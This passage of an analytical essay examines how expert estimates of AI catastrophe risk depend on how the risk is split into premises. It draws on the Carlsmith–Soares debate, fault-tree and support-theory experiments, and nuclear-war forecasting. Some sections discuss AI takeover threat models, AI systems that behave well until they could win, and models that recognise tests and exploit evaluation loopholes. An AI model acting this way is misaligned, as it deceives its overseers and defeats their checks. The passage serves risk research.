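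The 2030 questions will also show which group was better at predicting AI over seven years, though some questions are much better for this than others. If evaluators find the three dangerous abilities, the concerned group will have given that outcome 25 times the probability the sceptics did (25% against 1%). If they don't, the sceptics will have given the actual outcome only 1.3 times the probability the concerned group did (99% against 75%), which is weak evidence of greater skill. A better test is whether the United States would require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group gave this 80% and the sceptics 10%, so a "yes" would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. The median participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the risk at all, so anyone who selected questions only by their value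 of information would have left this one out.

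## Errors that the breakdown itself introduces

The way a risk is divided into premises can make the overall estimate too low or too high, even when experts answer every question honestly and competently.

### Premises with a shared cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires four premises to be true, and an expert gives each one a 50% chance. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

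Now suppose that all four depend on how well governments and companies handle dangerous technology. The expert thinks they are equally likely to handle it badly or well. If they handle it badly, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if they handle it well, each has a 10% chance. Each premise taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all four are true is now

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

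or about 33%, more than five times the first answer.

The expert can get the same 33% from the chain rule. Each premise that comes true is evidence of bad handling, and that makes the next premise more likely.

| Premise | Chance of bad handling, given the earlier premises | Chance the premise is true, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
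| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% |

The 6.25% figure was too low because the expert used 50% for all four factors, when the last three should have been 82%, 89% and 90%.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a similar mistake in a criminal trial. Prosecutors in England charged Sally Clark with murder after two of her babies died suddenly. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one unexplained death in a family like hers was about 1 in 8,500, and multiplied that by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But children of the same parents share genes and a home, so one such death may make another more likely. If it raised the chance of a second death to 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the chance of two would be 1 in 850,000. The jury convicted Clark in 1999, and an appeal court overturned the verdict in 2003, freeing her.

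An earlier premise can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth is that it goes on to disempower nearly everyone. Damage on that scale would show that dangerous systems had escaped control, but it might also frighten governments into stopping them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated this with Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). Soares expected governments to waste any warning, as he thought they were wasting the one from COVID-19. He predicted that they would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans, and even to threats to bomb other countries'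 computing centres. Soares agreed that such an attack might have that effect, but he didn't expect one, because he thought AI would pass too quickly through the stage at which it could do that much damage but not kill everyone.

Researchers can test whether survey respondents take the conditions into account by asking a random half for the probability of the fourth premise on its own, and the other half for its probability assuming the first three are true. If the two halves give the same answer even though most respondents say the premises have a common cause, they are probably ignoring the condition.

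The writer of the premises can also turn the shared cause into a premise. Carlsmith told Soares that a good formulation does this with any factor that ties the others together. He suggested three candidates for AI: a sudden, concentrated jump in capability, a generally incompetent response by civilisation, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who thinks catastrophe likely, is right about the subject in general. Experts would then estimate each of the other premises twice, with and without the shared cause. This nearly doubles the number of questions, but it reveals disagreements about the shared cause that would otherwise look like several separate disagreements.

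### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to at most 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

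Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, uses this case to explain how a long list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. People may forget to condition on the earlier stages. Even if they remember, they rarely imagine a surprising success vividly enough to revise the later probabilities as much as they would if it happened. They may also overlook routes that skip a stage. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the supposed sixth stage, a fight at the party convention. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, and a sceptic has a motive to keep adding stages.

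In a passage quoted on Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that people avoid assigning very high probabilities because doing so sounds overconfident, so anyone can drive the apparent probability of an event towards zero by dividing the event into enough stages. Twenty stages at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 1%. He calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it.

Silver's forecast is weak evidence for a rule that broad. People remember it because it failed, and a fair test would also include multi-stage forecasts about candidates who lost. Even Arbital allows that a low probability might have been reasonable in August 2015. It objects to the implied 50% chance that Trump would get through each of the last two stages if he had already got through the first four.

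Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. He argued that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the total will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the format more than the evidence. Soares's own quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six premises he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer list lowered his total by 8 points even though he was on guard against the effect.

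Carlsmith's numbers don't fit the simple version of this objection. If he had been choosing comfortable middling credences, they should have been similar on both lists, but their geometric mean was 61% on the six-premise list and 36% on the three-premise list. If he had kept to 61% on the shorter list, the overall probability would have been 23% instead of about 5%. He evidently adjusted for the length of the list. He already knew the six-premise result, however, so the adjustment shows that he was consistent but not that 5% was right.

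The objection is also weaker against people who give very low numbers. A preference for the middle of the scale can't explain why a reviewer would give one premise 0.1%, though the format might still have misled him about what the earlier premises would imply.

Carlsmith agreed that fallacies of this kind are a concern in his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but he didn't think that refusing to decompose a claim would solve the problem. He gave Soares the example of a prediction that someone who has just won the lottery will be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Treating this as a single question would hide how many unlikely things have to happen together. He thought the argument about AI has at least two or three separate parts, because AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail to do it. Reasonable people can have different doubts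 about each part.

Carlsmith has the stronger argument about the method. The chain rule is exact for any number of premises if the conditional probabilities are right, and without the breakdown nobody could have discovered that his disagreement with Soares is spread over all three premises. But Soares and Yudkowsky are right about the psychology. People find it hard to condition on several events that would surprise them, and a long list gives them more chances to make mistakes. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was higher than the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their premise estimates, as Soares and Yudkowsky would predict, though combining medians also distorts that comparison.

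### How catastrophe happens and how safety is reached

Carlsmith also restated his premises as ways for things to go well, because some people feel it is more rigorous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them. People who do this should give low probabilities to the reasons for optimism too.

Soares replied that his objection still applies to the reversed version. In Carlsmith's chain, a catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true, so in the reversed version any one of their opposites is enough to prevent it. Middling probabilities therefore favour survival in both versions. Someone who gives each premise 50% gets a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe from the original and the equivalent 63 in 64 chance of survival from the reversed version.

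Soares suggested comparing the chain of premises with a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity's survival until 2070 required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously and is good at it. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these figures, which weren't his own estimates, to show that the same modest-looking uncertainty could produce a pessimistic answer.

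Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three. Researchers might solve an easy problem in ten years, or a mediocre research culture might be good enough. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that all three are needed, and a 90% chance of survival if they aren't. The overall chance of survival then rises from 22.5% to 0.5 × 22.5% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 56%. A breakdown can miss ways to reach the outcome just as easily when it lists requirements for safety as when it lists steps to disaster.

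Eli Lifland wanted to start from a state of lasting safety partly because he thought a chain of premises about dangerous AI systems makes readers imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask how likely it is to take over. But safety requires that no developer anywhere releases such a system. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of releasing one. The chance that at least one does is 33% in the first year and 98% over ten years. A reader who imagines a single careful company would give a much lower figure. Lifland's own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 30%.

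Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought that a question about reaching a good future in general would bring in too much else, including wars, the misuse of safe AI, and futures that are merely disappointing. This can be avoided by limiting the question to how likely it is that, by 2070, either nobody can build a system capable of disempowering humanity or everyone who can has a reliable way to control it. Lifland's complaint about the number of developers still holds after Carlsmith's reply, but the writer can keep the chain and repair the premise by stating that it concerns all developers over the whole period.

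### Catastrophes outside the chain

A chain gives the probability that the catastrophe happens in one particular way. The full probability has a second term:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) × P(catastrophe if they are) + P(at least one false) × P(catastrophe if so)

Carlsmith's first five premises have a joint probability of 5.4%, and including the sixth lowers this to 5.1%. At least one of the first five is false in 94.6% of futures. If 2% of those futures still ended in catastrophe, the total risk would be about 7%. If 10% did, the total would be nearly 15%, and the six premises would account for only about a third of it.

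Carlsmith thought that little of the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI came from cases where one or more of his premises were false. His last three premises are true in almost any story in which such systems ruin humanity's future, so only the earlier ones are likely to be false when the conclusion is true. He told Soares that he didn't think such cases made up close to half of the risk. Soares thought some risk came from systems that nobody meant to release, and from surprising exceptions to one clause or another.

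The gap is much larger if the question is about AI catastrophes in general. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

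Her example is set in 2040, when AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch everyone, people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

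An expert might fear a catastrophe in which AI systems need not plan strategically or seek power for themselves. It may not matter how hard it is to give these systems the right goals, either. This expert could reject several of Carlsmith's premises, and would therefore look like a sceptic on a questionnaire based on his argument.

Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about existential risk with people who worry about present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They could agree on many premises about how those harms weaken institutions. But her scenario shows only that a collapse caused by such harms is conceivable, and she does not estimate its probability. As in any other chain, the premise that the collapse would be permanent needs its own evidence, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and depressions. A definition can also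 exclude a scenario before anyone has estimated its probability. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which would rule out a slow build-up.

Accumulating risks also need a different calculation. Suppose AI may cause five serious problems, each with an independent 30% chance, and society can cope with any two but not three. Treating all five as premises and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, but the chance that at least three occur is 16%. Reliability engineers model this with a "voting gate", which opens when a given number of its inputs fail. If the problems make each other more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects, the probability is higher.

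Survey organisers can look for missing pathways by asking experts to suppose that the catastrophe has happened and estimate how likely it is that each premise was false. An expert who answers 60% for the premise about strategic planning is mostly worried about something outside the chain, and the organisers should ask what it is.

### Pruned trees and longer lists

People tend to give too little weight to an "other" category meant to cover missing pathways. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

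Some participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, but without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree had put 7.8% there, and the missing branches should have raised the figure to 46.8%. In their later account, *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that it only doubled. Participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that cars fail to start less often.

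Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience but were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Unlike the mechanics, who had repaired these faults, experts on AI risk have never seen the event they are estimating, so there is little reason to expect them to notice what a questionnaire leaves out.

Correcting this bias requires knowing its cause. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, call these explanations availability, ambiguity and credibility. Asking respondents to list causes themselves before they see the tree would help with availability. Clear definitions would help with ambiguity, and a warning that the tree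 is incomplete would help with credibility.

Adding branches creates the opposite problem. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offer a general theory of such results. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Naming the components of an event usually raises its judged probability.

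In one experiment, participants gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Doctors at Stanford University showed the same pattern when given a description of an emergency department patient. When the form named only two diagnoses, the doctors gave an average of 50% to "none of the above". Other doctors saw a form that named three more diagnoses, and their average probabilities for those three and the remaining "none of the above" added up to 69%.

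One possible explanation is that people take the naming of an item as a hint that it is important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, using the last digit of each person's telephone number as the number. The digit couldn't be a hint about family size, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

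Listing components can lower the probability people give instead of raising it. Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that this happened when the description named an atypical example. For instance, "AI causes a catastrophe by disabling satellites or in some other way" might get a lower probability than "AI causes a catastrophe", because the reader pictures something unlikely and forgets the rest.

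These experiments show that the answers are inconsistent, but they don't show which answer is right. One broad question may miss dangers that respondents would take seriously if someone mentioned them, but a questionnaire that names ten pathways may exaggerate the total, because people are reluctant to give any pathway a very low probability. If respondents give ten independent pathways 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

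Dividing a catastrophe into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate, and dividing it into alternative ways it could happen tends to raise it. The person who writes the breakdown therefore has a lot of influence over the total. A campaigner could push the total up or down by choosing how to divide the claim, even if every question were accurate and fair.

### Does decomposition make estimates more accurate?

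Most tests of decomposition have used questions whose answers someone can look up. In 1975 Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in a year. The other answered a series of easier questions, such as how large the population was, and the researchers combined the answers into an estimate. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, especially for quantities that participants knew little about.

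Later results were mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong published a larger test in 1994, with 280 people and ten problems. Decomposition helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but otherwise it often made estimates worse. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin asked people for probability distributions in a 1993 study and found that decomposition did not improve accuracy or calibration. In a 2001 review, MacGregor recommended decomposition for highly uncertain quantities and direct estimates for the rest.

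Decomposition can help because errors in the parts partly cancel out. Suppose an estimate is the product of four numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4 (2 to the power √4). That is an improvement for someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 10. But if all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16, which is worse than the direct guess.

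Catastrophes resemble the almanac questions on which decomposition worked best in that people are extremely uncertain about them. They differ in ways that matter more:

- Someone who doesn't know how much film Americans use may know roughly how many Americans there are. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how likely a trillion-dollar AI disaster is to become permanent.
- The formula for film sales is correct by definition, while a list of steps to a catastrophe may leave out half of the ways it could happen.
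- Errors about a population and about the price of film have little to do with each other. Errors about the later stages of an AI catastrophe probably have common causes, such as too much or too little faith in governments.

The experiments therefore give only weak support to the claim that decomposition makes estimates of catastrophic risk more accurate. A closer test would use several hundred questions that resolve within a year or two, each about a political or technological event that depends on three or four earlier ones. Organisers would randomly assign forecasters to answer each question directly or in steps, then compare the scores. This would show whether people can handle conditional probabilities when they have to imagine several surprises in a row, though it wouldn't test estimates of events that have never happened.

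Decomposition is useful for finding disagreements even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Two experts may both be wrong about every premise, but their answers can still show which premise they should discuss first. But an error in the breakdown can create a false disagreement or hide a real one, so the organisers need ways to catch such errors.

### Cross-checking the total

The easiest check is to ask experts for the probability of the whole catastrophe before they see the premises. Suppose an expert first says 10%, then gives each of six premises a 50% conditional probability, which makes the product 1.6%. She would need about 68% on each premise to reach 10%. The interviewer can show her both results and ask whether she wants to raise some conditional probabilities, lower the direct estimate, or add a pathway that the premises left out. All three are legitimate, and her choice shows where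 the error lies. The interviewer shouldn't tell her which number to prefer, because her direct estimate may just be a figure she heard from colleagues.

A second check is to ask about the risk in both directions. One random half of the sample could estimate the chance of catastrophe by a given date, and the other half the chance of reaching that date without one. The two averages should add up to 100%. Each half would also break its own question into things that must all happen, as Soares suggested. His illustrative 22.5% for survival and Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe add up to 27.5%, so a person who accepted both lists would leave almost three-quarters of all futures unaccounted for. The organisers could then ask what happens in those futures. In some, people would survive without much time to prepare, and in others, AI would cause a disaster that isn't on Carlsmith's list.

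A further safeguard is to have two people, preferably ones who disagree about the risk, each write a different breakdown of the same outcome. One might follow the order of events, as Carlsmith's does. The other might start from shared causes, such as how fast AI improves and how well governments respond, and ask for the probability of catastrophe in each combination. With two causes and two levels of each, the second version needs three questions about the causes and four about the catastrophe. Different respondents should answer each version, since anyone who has completed one will try to match its total in the other. If the sceptics' estimate is ten times higher in the second version, a low total from the first is poor evidence of what they believe about the risk. The organisers should publish both totals and find out which futures only one of the breakdowns covers.

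## Premises that evidence cannot settle in time

A well-designed questionnaire can prevent many errors in a breakdown, but it can't supply evidence that nobody is able to collect. Premises resist testing for four main reasons:

- The event has never happened and would end the experiment. An example is the premise that a crisis between nuclear powers would escalate to all-out war.
- The premise concerns systems that don't exist yet, such as AI far more capable than any human.
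- The outcome depends on how people respond to the warning. "Governments will fail to contain a dangerous AI system" may become false because somebody published it.
- The premise is a value judgment or a definition, such as the claim that a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe even if people lived well.

Several of these reasons can apply to one premise. The first three all make it hard to test Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity.

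### Decades without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and nobody has used one in an attack in the 77 years since. If the probability of a nuclear war is p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of war per year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.4% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

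A constant risk of 7% a year is therefore very hard to believe. Graves uses the same calculation in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* to reject the top of a published range of 0.0001% to 7%. But 77 years of peace are only twice as probable at 0.1% a year as at 1%, so someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 2 to 1. The choice matters because, over the next century, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of war and a 0.1% rate gives about 10%.

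A record of survival is even weaker evidence about human extinction, which would leave nobody to count it.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier surveys of nuclear risk and presents a new one, the largest so far. The next table shows some of the medians. The yearly rates for 2024 are calculated over 20 years.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
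|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 specialists, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
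| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Some of this spread is reasonable, since a single attack is more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But experts also disagree widely about the same event. Scouras (2019) shows in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that individual answers to the 2005 question ranged from 0 to 100%. Only 18 of the 79 respondents gave answers in the most common range, 1% to 9%.

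Enough time has passed to refute the highest estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right and the risk had stayed constant, the chance of going the next 19 years without an attack would have been only 1.4%. A similar period without an attack could not show whether an estimate of 0.05% a year was right or ten times too high.

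Breaking the risk into stages shows which part nobody can measure. Stanford engineer Martin Hellman considered only crises involving Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that 33% of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the three estimates gives a risk of nuclear use from such crises of between 0.2% and 1% a year.

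The first two of Hellman's figures imply a major crisis about every 50 years. Graves counted two major crises of any kind, over Cuba in 1962 and after a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimated that such crises occur every 57 years on average. The results are close, though they rest on very few events and don't cover the same kinds of crisis.

People disagree much more about the last stage. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between 1 in 3 and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at up to 1 in 100. If one major crisis occurs every 50 years, the annual risk of war is 1% using Kennedy's upper figure and 0.02% using Bundy's.

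Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* cites the two men's estimates as evidence that nobody can judge between subjective probabilities. That is too pessimistic about the earlier stages. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Such a list can show how often false alarms happen and which safeguards stopped them, but not how close any incident came to war, because readers will disagree about whether luck or the safeguards prevented it.

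### AI systems that do not exist yet

Deaths caused by AI so far are a poor guide to the risk from future systems. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through these deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, while people are worried about what comes later. It is harder to tell whether experiments on today's models reveal anything about far more capable ones.

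Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that such experiments reveal very little. They say engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but the ideas have to work on the first attempt once AI would succeed if it tried. They also put little weight on the friendliness of today's chatbots. Many different underlying goals could produce the same pleasant behaviour, because developers trained these models to imitate human writing and then rewarded them for friendly answers.

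Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three people at the AI company Mechanize, give the best reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They deny that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They argue that AI systems will pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, they can't easily be shut down but can't take over the world either, and that people will be able to observe problems and correct them during this stage. Their example is OpenAI, which made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing faults and fixing the next version. They also argue that suspecting AI systems of hidden motives without specific evidence is as silly as suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

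Gradual progress answers only part of the worry, because releasing and fixing systems removes only the faults that appear while people can still fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that behaves well because it would lose a fight, and such a system could keep behaving well through the whole middle stage. But they haven't shown that training will produce such systems, and the example of the colleague with cookies is a fair warning against treating a possible motive as a likely one. The example is a little too comforting, though, because people have long experience with colleagues and none with machines that could overpower them.

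Researchers could test part of the disagreement by measuring how often several generations of models break a rule when they appear to be unobserved, then publishing a predicted rate for the next generation before training it. A run of accurate predictions would support Barnett and colleagues, while a sudden change in behaviour would support Yudkowsky and Soares. But even a perfect run would cover only models that people could still control. The results would also be weaker because models can recognise tests and, according to Bengio and colleagues, increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

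Governments have to choose a policy before researchers settle the question. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If astronomers warn that an asteroid will hit the Earth and engineers divert it, the missed impact does not show that the warning was wrong. The astronomers can calculate where the asteroid would have gone if left alone. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody can make such a calculation for AI. AI would not exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.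 The reader concludes that probabilities are useless here.

Forecasters can account for how people respond to a warning by including the response in the question. Christiano, for example, gave a 15% chance of an AI takeover if people try to prevent it and about 50% if they don't. Someone who issues a warning could publish three numbers: the risk if nobody responds, the risk if people do, and the chance that they will. If these are 20%, 2% and 75%, the overall risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2%, or 6.5%. If people respond and no disaster follows, the 20% remains untested. If they ignore the warning and no disaster follows, the forecaster loses only a little credibility relative to a rival who had put the risk at 1%, because the forecaster had given an 80% chance of no disaster and the rival 99%.

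Even a successful policy may leave little evidence that it worked. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six policies, including a secure crisis communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Halving the 5% risk would raise the chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe from about 95% to 97.5%, so reaching 2045 safely would hardly help show whether the policies had worked.

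Researchers can learn more from the steps in between. Historians can find out whether officials changed course because of a warning. Engineers can remove a safeguard from a copy of an AI system in an isolated laboratory and see whether the predicted failure occurs. Reassuring forecasts need the same scrutiny, because companies that believe one may spend less on safety, which could make the forecast wrong.

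### When the premise is a value judgment

In their review of Carlsmith's report, the superforecasters gave a median of 40% to the premise that permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95%. Replacing his 95% with 40% would reduce his total from 5.1% to 2.2% without changing any of his estimates of what will happen.

No experiment could show which figure is right, but some of the difference may come from different forecasts. Two people might both expect mass death or misery in 40% of the futures in which humans lose control, and comfortable lives without political power in the other 60%. One answers 40% because he counts only the futures with mass death or misery as catastrophes, while the other answers 100% because he counts any permanent loss of control. Someone else might answer 40% because he is unsure whether losing control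 is terrible in itself, which is a doubt about ethics.

A survey can separate these answers by asking respondents how likely each of several futures is if humans lose control, and then whether they would call that future an existential catastrophe. Evidence about how AI systems treat people who depend on them would bear on the first question. People can test their answers to the second only against other cases and each other's arguments, and they may still disagree.

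Koçak and colleagues separate the causal questions in a dispute about jobs from the questions of value. OpenAI head Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and data could help answer these causal questions. They also disagree about questions of value, such as how to weigh change against stability and whether a transition that is good on average still calls for government action.

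### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that nobody can check a p(doom) against records, as anyone could with John Graunt's 1662 calculation of child mortality. Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and all of them fail for extinction caused by AI:

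- Past cases: insurers use records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to superintelligent AI has ever existed.
- A reliable theory: physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small ones and the energy of an impact, but there is no such theory of technology and politics.
- A good record on other questions: skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scoring hardly detects people who overestimate rare events.

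They illustrate the scoring problem with two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which one is better. But they assume that the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the 1% minimum affects only one event in a hundred. Using only unlikely events would require far fewer forecasts. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, her estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen. It would still be difficult to find 300 events that resemble an AI takeover.

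Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against relying on a precise figure. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasts made for research or private decisions.

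Barnett and colleagues make a different complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should make predictions about current models. If it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do, they say, nobody can refute it in time. They accuse the two of explaining each new result afterwards instead of predicting it.

Demanding advance predictions is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory has already done badly, because people rarely if ever catch today's models plotting to kill everyone. The absence of such plots is evidence against the theory only if the theory predicts them, in which case it is testable and has failed a test. The optimistic view has the same problem. "AI will stay safe when it becomes powerful" and "AI will behave well until it can win" may both predict the good behaviour we see today, in which case that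 behaviour favours neither.

Defenders of risk estimates point out that parts of the argument are testable, including the cruxes that resolve by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, and that success with them is evidence of skill at similar questions. Evidence can bear on the whole claim, since the risk has to fall if an essential early premise turns out false. But testing some premises can't make the total precise. Hellman could have measured the rate of crises perfectly and still faced the fifty-fold gap between Kennedy's upper estimate and Bundy's.

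Policymakers also can't avoid judgments of probability by refusing to state them. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the hawks wanted the option most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, and the doves wanted the option least likely to lead to nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats both as forecasting, whether or not the participants would have called it that. When someone told Graves that he was merely speculating and that they would not speculate themselves, he replied that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as assuming the risk is negligible.

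Words can mislead as badly as numbers. In 1961 the American military chiefs put the chance of a successful invasion at the Bay of Pigs at 30%, but described it to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. These cases support stating assumptions openly, but they don't show that any published estimate of AI risk is accurate.

A rough estimate may be enough for a particular decision. Hellman notes that a nuclear risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, while at 1% a year a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. Aryeh Englander, who is writing a PhD on AI risk, suggests on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog that analysts first work out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth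 the money only if the chance is above 10%, so experts who put the chance at 1% and 30% will disagree about it. If it costs $100 million, the threshold is 0.1%, and both should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. He added that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Englander is right that a confident dismissal needs evidence too, but his point doesn't support either restricting AI development or leaving it unrestricted. The disagreement over who bears the burden of proof is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants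 to restrict other people's freedom, while someone who thinks that companies are exposing the public to danger without its consent would put it on the companies.

### Agreement without evidence

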